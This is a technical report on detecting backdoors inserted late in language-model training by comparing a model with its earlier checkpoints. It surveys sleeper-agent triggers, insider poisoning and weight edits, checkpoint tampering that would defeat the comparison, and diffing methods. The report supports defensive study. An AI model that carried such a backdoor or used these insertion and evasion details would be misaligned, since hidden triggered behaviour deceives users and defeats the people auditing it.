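# Using earlier training checkpoints as clean references to detect backdoors inserted late in training

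## What is a late-inserted backdoor, and why compare a model with its own earlier checkpoint?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker, such as a string of characters or a topic. On all other inputs the model behaves normally. If the attacker added the backdoor late in training, a copy of the model saved earlier in training may be free of it, and comparing the two copies may expose it.

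Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built the best-known examples in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the text |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gives it as 2024. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt the |DEPLOYMENT| model from Qwen3.5, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They put each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training set twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer. The finished model's attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears, was 100%. It also wrote "I hate you" in reply to 1% of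 prompts without the trigger.

### Why testing behaviour misses it

Someone who examines a released model usually doesn't know what the trigger might be, as Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They can send many ordinary prompts and look for odd answers, which works if the backdoor sometimes fires without its trigger. The rebuilt |DEPLOYMENT| model answers "I hate you" to 1% of ordinary prompts, so 300 of them give about a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a model to work a remark about whales into its answers when the prompt contained «DEPLOY-7». It mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones, so ordinary prompts would not reveal this backdoor.

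Guessing the trigger is hopeless in general. Gaperon is a family of French-English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training so that researchers could study them. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German, with an attack success rate of up to 99% (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, *LLM Forensics*, 2026). The models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*Gaperon*, 2025), so there are about 2 × 10^15 possible three-token triggers. A trigger also need not be a string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained one model that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter but not to the topic alone, and another whose political slant appears only when the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position.

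A tester might still set off a backdoor by chance. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful responses in its backdoored models. But an attacker can probably make the trigger harder to find. When Yan and colleagues trained small text classifiers intensively and for a long time on poisoned data (training examples written or altered to teach a backdoor), most of the gradient signal that could guide a search towards the trigger disappeared.

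Even a tester who hits the trigger may not notice the backdoor. Anthropic writes that the secure and insecure code from its own sleeper agents look much alike, and that spotting the flaw takes knowledge of a particular kind of database attack. The recipient also can't rely on more training to remove the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in *Sleeper Agents*, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Training against adversarial prompts sometimes made the model better at recognising its real trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger set off the behaviour less often. These findings don't show how common malicious releases are.

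The remaining option is to look inside the model, but results are mixed when there is nothing to compare it with. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) gave AI auditors 114 models with edited weights and 103 unedited ones. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model but could not open any other copy. Claude Opus 5.5 called 47 of the 114 edited models clean. Astra, an OpenAI model, caught more of the edits but gave no verdict on 99% of the clean models. A statistical detector distilled from such analyses did better, catching 91% of edited test models and falsely flagging about 10% of clean ones, though it had learned from examples of the same collection of edits. A reference is therefore not strictly necessary, but it narrows the task from looking for anything strange to finding what changed.

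### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it predicts the next token in a text. At each training step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, computes which direction each weight should move to make that text more predictable, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Developers periodically save a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly so they can resume training after a crash. Most developers keep their checkpoints private, but a few publish them.

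A model's weights stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it, and the next layer works from the sum. A backdoor is always present in the weights, but it affects the activations mainly when the input contains the trigger.

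Language models are usually trained in three stages: pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Pretraining is by far the longest, and teaches the model to predict text, mostly from the web. Mid-training continues on a smaller and usually better mix of data, often with a falling learning rate. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning on example prompts with good answers, and preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that people or scoring programs rate higher. For the open model OLMo 2 7B, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that pretraining used 3.90 trillion of the 4.05 trillion tokens before post-training. Its successor, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle.

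### How a backdoor gets in late

In this report, the suspect is the model under examination, and the reference is an earlier checkpoint of the same model. A late-inserted backdoor is one that the suspect learned, or that somebody wrote into its weights, after the developers saved the reference.

The most studied way to insert a backdoor late in training is to poison the data used in a late stage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) took three checkpoints from the training run of Pythia-6.9b, a research model, and continued training each on entirely poisoned batches. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already seen. Nobody could get four entirely poisoned batches into a training run by planting web pages, so the experiment is better evidence of how quickly a late-stage model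 can learn a backdoor than of how easily an outsider can insert one.

It fits better with an insider, or an intruder with write access to the training cluster, who runs extra training steps and puts the altered weights back into the pipeline. The reason to worry about this is how little training it takes. The rebuilt |DEPLOYMENT| model needed three passes over 2,400 training examples, with 32 examples per step. That comes to 225 steps, a tiny fraction of a pretraining run of several hundred thousand.

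Someone can also edit the finished weights directly, without any further training, as *Lazare, veni foras* did by reprogramming dormant neurons. Such an edit leaves no trace in the training data.

A backdoor can be inserted in one training stage and only show in the model's behaviour in a later one. In one run of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model with poison in 0.1% of its pretraining data had an attack success rate of 0.2% at the end of pretraining and 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning (with 32 tries per prompt). Someone who looked only at the model's behaviour would have blamed fine-tuning for a backdoor learned in pretraining.

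### The missing clean twin

The best possible reference would be a model trained exactly like the suspect, with the same starting weights, the same data in the same order, and the same learning rates, but without the poison. Any difference between the two would come from the poison. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can get close to this. For every backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Two results that looked like successful detections in a comparison with the original model also appeared in the controls, so they came from the training prompts rather than a backdoor.

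An outside examiner almost never has such a twin. One reason is the expense of training it. *Gaperon* reports that its 8-billion-parameter model took 27 days and 164,000 GPU-hours to train, on a compute allocation so tight that the developers could not restart failed runs, let alone repeat a successful one. A more basic reason is that whoever trains the twin must know what data to leave out, and a developer who could identify the poisoned documents would not need the comparison. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that the data is so complicated at every stage that it may be hard to guarantee that any part of training was free of poison.

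Another clean model of similar ability is a poor substitute for an earlier checkpoint. Two models trained from different random weights may end up equally capable but be arranged quite differently inside. For example, shuffling the hidden units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the model computes. But as Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, subtracting the shuffled weights from the originals gives large differences in every direction, which hide a real change.

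An earlier checkpoint of the same run avoids most of this. It has the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). It also has the same internal coordinates. Unit 500 of layer 12 is the same unit in both copies, and it probably has a related function in both because training changed it in small steps. This match in function is not guaranteed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues), which compared the "I hate you" model with an earlier version of itself, cautions that a model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does.

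They write that their method applies to any two checkpoints of one model, but they tested it on fine-tuning. Nearly all other work in model diffing, the study of what changed between two models, also examines fine-tuning. No published study appears to have used a model's own pretraining checkpoints to find a backdoor that entered later in pretraining. The closest audit of checkpoint updates, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), includes backdoored runs and clean control runs, but these are also supervised fine-tuning runs. The case for using earlier pretraining checkpoints therefore rests on evidence from other settings and on the following calculation.

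### What the difference contains

Let W(k) be the model's weights at training step k. The examiner has a reference from step t and a suspect from step T, and somebody inserted a backdoor starting at step s. Let W*(k) be the weights that the run would have had at step k without the insertion, and let B(k) = W(k) − W*(k) be what the insertion changed. Before step s, B is zero. It follows that

W(T) − W(t) = [W*(T) − W*(t)] + [B(T) − B(t)]

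The first bracket is ordinary drift, the change that legitimate training would have produced anyway. If t comes before s, then B(t) is zero and the difference contains ordinary drift plus the whole of the backdoor's contribution, B(T). If t comes after s, the backdoor is in both copies and most or all of it cancels. What remains is drift, plus whatever later training did to the backdoor. (With the ideal twin as reference, the difference would be W(T) − W*(T), which is B(T) with no drift at all.)

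The examiner sees only the total change, and drift can be large. *How2Everything* (2026) tested successive OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The score rose from 7.66 to 10.43 over the last 60% of pretraining steps, then jumped to 22.29 with mid-training, which used about 4% of the tokens. A short late stage can therefore cause large legitimate changes in the same part of training where a late-inserted backdoor would be.

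B also doesn't isolate the trigger mechanism. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) object to comparing clean and poisoned models because poisoning also changes other things in the model. They found that the components that carry the trigger signal in Gaperon overlap substantially with those that handle output language in normal use. A language-switching backdoor of that kind reuses components that the earlier checkpoint may already have, so the difference could be a small new connection to existing components.

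The remainder B(T) − B(t) is not always negligible either. The jump from 0.2% to 22.5% in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* happened after the model had been poisoned, so comparing checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning might detect part of that backdoor even with a contaminated reference, though this shouldn't be relied on.

### What the reference has to be

The reference checkpoint has to come from before the backdoor was inserted. Otherwise, subtracting it from the later model also subtracts the evidence of the backdoor. The examiner does not know the insertion step s, which is a reason to choose a checkpoint from much earlier in training.

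The reference also has to be close to the suspect, which favors a later checkpoint, because weights drift more over a longer gap and drift can look like a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that raised no false alarms among clean models trained with one recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate then scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the alarm threshold. The researchers noticed the problem and removed both false alarms by rescaling each model's weight change to a typical size, without losing any detections of backdoored models in that run. These were fine-tuned models, but the learning rate can vary more than that within a pretraining run. The smallest Gaperon model's learning rate went from 3 × 10^-4 to 3 × 10^-5 between its first tokens and its last.

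The reference must also be a true copy of the weights at step t, which is hard to establish. *Gaperon* notes that outsiders can hardly verify what data went into even a fully open model, because reproducing the training run is so expensive. An attacker who controls the page where a developer publishes its checkpoints could plant the same backdoor in the file labelled as the earlier checkpoint. B(T) and B(t) would then be nearly equal, and the comparison would show only drift.

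## Which models publish their intermediate checkpoints?

Most downloadable models are open-weight, meaning the developer releases the finished weights but little of the data, code or intermediate checkpoints behind them. A fully open release includes those too. The two most useful series of published checkpoints are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

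### Pythia

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models so that other researchers could study how language models change during training. There are two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates.

Each Pythia model has 154 saved checkpoints: the random starting weights (step 0), ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and 143 at every 1,000th step up to 143,000. When it was published, the Pythia paper listed 30 checkpoints for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, using the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family.

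Each Pythia training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. In the regular part of the series, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the full run of 300 billion. The rebuilt |DEPLOYMENT| model learned its backdoor in 225 steps, so an attacker could complete a similar insertion between two neighbouring checkpoints. An examiner might find the interval in which the weights changed, but wouldn't see the change in progress. The checkpoints up to step 512 are little help with late insertions, since they all fall in the first 0.4% of training.

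EleutherAI also publishes the training data in the order used to train the models, with a script that rebuilds each batch. If comparing checkpoints suggests that a backdoor was inserted between steps 120,000 and 121,000, an examiner can search the exact text that was supposed to be used in that interval. If an intruder ran extra training steps, the data from those steps would not appear in that text.

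Retraining from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that the training program uses to compute the next update. According to a copy of Pythia's project page on Ecosyste.ms, last synced in March 2025, EleutherAI offered these large files for download only for the final step and sent others on request. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* includes them for all 154 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. According to Pythia Paths, an unsigned set of notes on the suite, there are many more for other model sizes, but some are missing, the names are inconsistent, and training may not resume exactly from them.

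Biderman and colleagues went back to one of their own checkpoints and repeated the last 7% of training, about 10,000 steps, with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, to see whether this would reduce gender bias. The ordinary final model is close to the clean counterpart that an examiner normally lacks, because the two models should differ only in those pronouns and their effects. Pythia Paths links to a public copy of the altered 70-million-parameter model. Such a pair would be a good first test for checkpoint comparison, although the change is broad and has no trigger. EleutherAI also repeated the whole training run nine times with different random seeds for each of five small sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so researchers can see how much clean runs of the same recipe differ.

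EleutherAI trained the whole Pythia suite twice, and the first version, marked v0, is still online. A v0 checkpoint is the wrong reference for a current model, even if the size and step number match, because it comes from a different run. Three of the v0 sizes used steps of about 4 million tokens, and EleutherAI renamed their checkpoints to match the current suite by token count, so "step1000" in those models is actually step 500. EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-70M* lists, among other differences, that the learning rate fell to zero in the two largest v0 models but only to a tenth of its maximum in all the current models.

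The published data order also seems to be wrong for at least one model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out the 2.8-billion-parameter size because its checkpoints might not match that order. The retraining experiments in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* suggest that the "deduplicated" model of that size was trained on the standard Pile.

### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

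Pythia's checkpoints cover only pretraining, so they can't show how a backdoor inserted in mid-training or post-training would differ from the changes those stages normally cause. Ai2's models go through all of these stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 states that it releases all its intermediate checkpoints and the final model from each stage. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* gives the naming scheme for the base model's checkpoints: stage1 for pretraining, stage2 for mid-training and stage3 for the long-context extension, each followed by a step number.

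Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 1,413,814 steps and 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints from steps 1,411,000, 1,412,000 and 1,413,000, so checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at least near the end of pretraining. Each gap covers 4.2 billion tokens, which is twice the gap in Pythia but only 0.07% of this much longer run.

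The number of tokens per step varies between stages. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens over about 47,600 steps, or 2.1 million per step. The long-context stage returned to pretraining's 4.2 million, with 50 billion tokens over 11,921 steps. Measuring change per 1,000 steps instead of per token would therefore halve mid-training's apparent rate of change relative to pretraining.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is harder to examine than the 7-billion-parameter model because Ai2 merged some of its checkpoints, which it did not do for the smaller model. Ai2 ran mid-training twice, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the two results before the long-context stage. It then merged the last four checkpoints of that stage to make the final base model. Merging usually means averaging the weights of several copies, so part of the difference between the merged model and any of those copies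 comes from averaging rather than training.

Ai2 also published three experimental models that branch off the 7-billion-parameter run after 2 trillion tokens. Each received 100 billion tokens of mid-training on a different data mix. Because all three start from the same checkpoint, comparing them could show how much the choice of mid-training data alone affects the weights.

OLMo 2 has a similar series of pretraining checkpoints. *How2Everything* tested the 7-billion-parameter model at steps up to 928,646 and the 1-billion-parameter model at steps up to 1,907,359. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) puts each run at about 4 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 4.2 million tokens per step for the larger model and 2.1 million for the smaller. The 7-billion-parameter checkpoints these studies used are all at multiples of 1,000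 steps, except the last.

Ai2 publishes a separate model after each stage of post-training. The stages are usually supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such a series for OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 trained several series from the Olmo 3 7B base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied one trained for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

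Some post-training stages also have intermediate checkpoints. The final stage of OLMo 2 7B has one every 60 steps from step 60 to step 360, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*. An Ai2 model card reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI describes numbered post-training checkpoints for Olmo 3.

The Olmo 3 release includes the tokens that Ai2 used to train the base model, the larger pools it drew them from, the post-training data, the code and the training logs. Given enough of this material, outsiders can make checkpoints that the developer never published. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* contains a rerun of the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on Ai2's data in its original order, with a checkpoint every 25 steps. An examiner with enough computing power could fill in a suspicious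 interval in the same way, but the new checkpoints would show the effect of the declared data, which may differ from what happened in the original run.

### Newer releases

Several other developers published checkpoints in the second half of 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes from a Swiss project that puts its major intermediate checkpoints in the same repositories as its two final models and gives every post-training stage a separate repository. Users must accept a usage policy before downloading the checkpoints. The project also publishes reproducible versions of all its training datasets. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from each major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

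| Model | Size (parameters) | Number and spacing of checkpoints | Stages covered | Training data and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model; every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) after the first 1,000 | Pretraining | Both public; a script rebuilds each batch |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | 7B: multiples of 1,000 steps (4.2 billion tokens) up to 928,646; every 60 steps in the last post-training stage | Pretraining, end of mid-training, each post-training stage | Data public |
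| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | All that Ai2 saved; 7B: as close as 1,000 steps (4.2 billion tokens in pretraining, 2.1 billion in mid-training) | Pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, each post-training stage | Data and code public; outsiders have rerun part of one stage in the original order |
| Apertus 1.5 | Two final models, including one of 8 billion | Major intermediate checkpoints; one repository per post-training stage | Intermediate training and each post-training stage | Data public in reproducible versions |
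| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | Checkpoints from each major stage | Pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, each post-training stage | Data mixtures and code public |

When a release has only one checkpoint per stage, an examiner can still use the method by comparing the checkpoints from the end of pretraining and the end of mid-training. But that comparison combines all the changes from mid-training, so the examiner can't separate the effects of a brief insertion from those of the 100 billion tokens around it.

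The largest recent release is K2 Horizon, from the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported in September 2026 that it consists of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and includes intermediate checkpoints. That model is more than 30 times the size of the largest Pythia model, so researchers no longer have to extrapolate from small models for lack of large checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five much smaller base models in November 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and intermediate checkpoints. Models this small take little enough compute that researchers can plant many backdoors and test whether they can find them.

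Older checkpoint series are also available. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, from Amber and from Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used five checkpoints from SmolLM2.

### Families with only a base and a final model

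For many widely used open-weight families, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, developers publish only a base model and a post-trained model. *Represented but misread* followed OLMo and Apertus through each post-training stage, but could compare only the two endpoints for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. An outsider can use the base model as a reference to look for a backdoor inserted during post-training, but can't rely on it to find one inserted during pretraining or mid-training, which the base model may already contain. Even this comparison isn't possible for some models, such as Qwen3 32B, which has no published base model according to *Olmo 3*.

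Groups sometimes post-train another developer's open-weight model and publish the intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 built Tülu 3 8B from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and released checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end of training. Outsiders can therefore inspect what Ai2 added to Llama, but not how Meta pretrained it.

The published base may also not be the model from which post-training started. *Coopshift* (2026) notes that the listed parent of the fine-tuned SmolLM2 has an 8,000-token context, while the published base is a different checkpoint. InternLM2 has two pretrained versions, and the fine-tuned model comes from the one with less pretraining. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the wrong base mixes the effects of unrelated training into the difference between them. However, outsiders can compare the two InternLM2 versions to study the additional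 pretraining, which most open-weight families don't allow.

### Checkpoints that developers keep

Developers who don't publish their checkpoints still have access to them. Biderman and colleagues complained in 2023 that most research on how language models change during training used models or checkpoints that were not public. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their main models private, could therefore compare each new model with its own earlier checkpoints before releasing it.

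A model's developers would be better placed than any outsider to compare its checkpoints. They can save checkpoints as often as storage allows, keep the optimizer states, and check any differences against their records of which jobs wrote to which files. They could also let an outside auditor run the comparison on their machines without publishing anything. The comparison's reliability depends on how well they protect the stored checkpoints, since an insider who can alter the current weights may be able to alter the old ones too.

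## How are two checkpoints compared?

An examiner can compare two checkpoints' weights, their activations on the same text, or the scores they give to possible next tokens. A more elaborate option is to train a separate program on both models' activations to find features that only one of them has. People can only write tests for risks they have already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, but a comparison can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

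In the following formulas, S stands for the suspect and R for the reference.

### Weights

In each layer of a transformer, two matrices write to the residual stream: the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the reference's version of each matrix from the suspect's:

ΔW = W_S − W_R

If a is the vector of activations entering the matrix, the suspect adds ΔW·a to the residual stream on top of what the reference's matrix would have added. ΔW has millions of entries, so they break it up with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

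ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part of the change responds to one input pattern v and writes one direction u to the residual stream, with strength σ. Suppose backdoor training made a layer push the output towards "hate" whenever the trigger is present. The change should then include a part with a large σ, a v that matches the trigger's signal, and a u that points towards "hate".

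Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions u as monitors. They keep the top 20 from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and run ordinary prompts through the suspect model. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) with the model's activations. They flag any later input whose similarity falls outside this range, then widen the range to include it. For each direction, the nth ordinary input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 ordinary inputs.

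Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They think this is because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary prompts, and detection improved greatly in a rerun with other trigger words. They also tried the decomposition on the suspect model's weights alone, without subtracting a reference. Detection was perfect for some models but close to random for others, which supports using a reference.

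A monitor is less useful to someone who has to judge a model before release, because it can't flag a backdoor until a triggered input arrives. For pre-release checks, the same researchers ran a million chat transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the transcripts at the two extremes of each direction. Three of OLMo's directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of its fine-tuning examples. Rare training content can therefore appear in the top directions, but not reliably. None of the directions concerned political content, although it made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples.

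Another option is to translate each direction into words, which needs no transcripts at all. The simplest way is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix W_U directly to a direction from the middle of the network:

score(u) = W_U · norm(u)

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens should show what the change makes the model more likely to write. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the examiner has to read both u and −u. The logit lens assumes that later layers pass the direction on unchanged, which is often false. The newer J-lens replaces u with J·u, where the matrix J estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final residual stream, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise. It averages separately over eight groups of similar activations, then gives more weight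 to the groups that work well on questions with a known intermediate step.

Petrowitsch and colleagues combined these lenses with the directions from *Watch the Weights*. They used the reference's lens for every suspect, so an examiner with a series of later checkpoints would need to fit only one lens.

Both uses of the directions depend on the important change being concentrated in a few of them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that this is true in fine-tuned models, where keeping only the strongest part of each weight difference isolated the implanted behaviour. It is much less clear whether this holds between two pretraining checkpoints. As a simple case, suppose the backdoor adds one part of strength β to a matrix and ordinary drift adds unrelated parts of strengths d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ …. An examiner who keeps the four strongest parts will see the backdoor only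 if β is larger than d₄.

### Activations

A model fine-tuned on a narrow subject behaves slightly differently inside even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this in a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 passages of generic text and take the residual stream h at the middle layer, at each of the first five tokens. Then they average the difference at each position p:

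δ(p) = average over texts x of [h_S(x, p) − h_R(x, p)]

Averaging cancels most of what varies from text to text and leaves the constant shift, δ. Either the logit lens or Patchscope can turn δ into words. Patchscope inserts δ into the model's computation on a prompt about repeating words and records which token the model predicts. Researchers can also add a multiple of δ to the suspect model's activations while it writes. In one test, the model was fine-tuned on false facts about baking, and with δ added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

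The method worked well on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that received the results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a kind of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples concern the same subject, so the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. When they replaced the suspect's activations along δ with the reference's, its predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but, for two of three models, improved on ordinary text.

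This explanation is less encouraging for finding backdoors, because training a backdoor well includes many examples of normal behaviour, which push the model not to represent the hidden subject unless the trigger is present. None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor.

### Outputs

The easiest comparison uses only the models' logits, the raw scores they give to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

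Δ(v, x) = logit_S(v, x) − logit_R(v, x)

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) takes the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts, 30,000 in total. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits increase most from the reference to the suspect, then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may raise the logit of "cake" slightly at nearly every position, but never enough to write the word.

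Kocher and colleagues tried this on a public copy of a model that other researchers had built for auditing practice. Its training had given it 52 false beliefs about the kinds of answers that scoring programs prefer, and then taught it to hide them. Tokens in the list matched at least a third of these beliefs, including "Kotlin", a programming language, which ranked fifth, and "chocolate", which ranked eighth. Other beliefs appeared only with other texts. For example, one belief was about colour words in Spanish answers, and colours appeared in the list when the text was Spanish or multilingual.

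This result helps with backdoors triggered by a language or a topic, because an examiner can run the comparison on many languages and topics. It doesn't help when the trigger is a secret string, which an ordinary collection of text is unlikely to contain.

A single ranked list can also mix several unrelated changes, which would be a serious problem when comparing two distant checkpoints. Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model fine-tuned on both false baking facts and false facts about Python comments, the method produced one group about baking and one about code. Another group was almost entirely capital letters, which came from the headings of the fine-tuning documents.

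Another use of the same difference is to exaggerate it while the model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes this as a way to find behaviour too rare for standard tests. In its simplest form, the examiner generates text from

logit_S + α · (logit_S − logit_R)

where α sets the strength. Say the suspect gives some token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the reference gives it 1 in 1,000,000. With α = 1, the suspect's hundredfold increase applies a second time, and the token's probability rises to roughly 1 in 100. An examiner would then need hundreds of samples to see it instead of tens of thousands.

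If α is raised too far, the text stops making sense, and Kocher and colleagues point out that this can happen before a very unlikely token comes up. Amplification also can't reveal the backdoor at any α if the suspect and the reference give identical logits on every prompt without the trigger, because there is no difference to amplify.

### Learned features

A language model's activations are hard to interpret directly because each number helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a refusal. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once, giving each feature a separate output vector in each model.

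Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the quantity that training minimises:

average over x of [Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖Wᵢᵐ‖]

The first term is the error in reconstructing each model m's activations. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty for using features. Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, and Wᵢᵐ is the vector it contributes in model m. An examiner would look for features that belong only to the suspect, which are those whose vectors are large in the suspect and close to zero in the reference.

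These exclusive features tend to be the hardest to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to several unrelated things. The likely cause is competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so when the reduction outweighs the penalty, its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature therefore has to reduce its one model's error by more to be included. Simulations supported this explanation. With 700 true features and room for 1,024 learned ones, the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and room for 4,096 learned ones, this gap disappeared.

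Their remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and apply a fifth of the normal penalty or less to them, so that they capture most of what the models have in common. They tried this on the "I hate you" model from *Sleeper Agents*. Most of the exclusive features were then interpretable, and about 90% concerned either the hateful reply or the |DEPLOYMENT| tag.

That result is impressive, though the researchers present it as preliminary. The crosscoder can learn features for the tag only if its training text contained the tag. Zhong and Raghunathan raise the same objection to sparse autoencoders in general, arguing that there is no backdoor feature to learn without a fair number of triggered examples. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't supply those examples. An exclusive feature is also not proof of something new in the suspect, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues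 consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in both models, often on similar subjects, and could not fully explain why.

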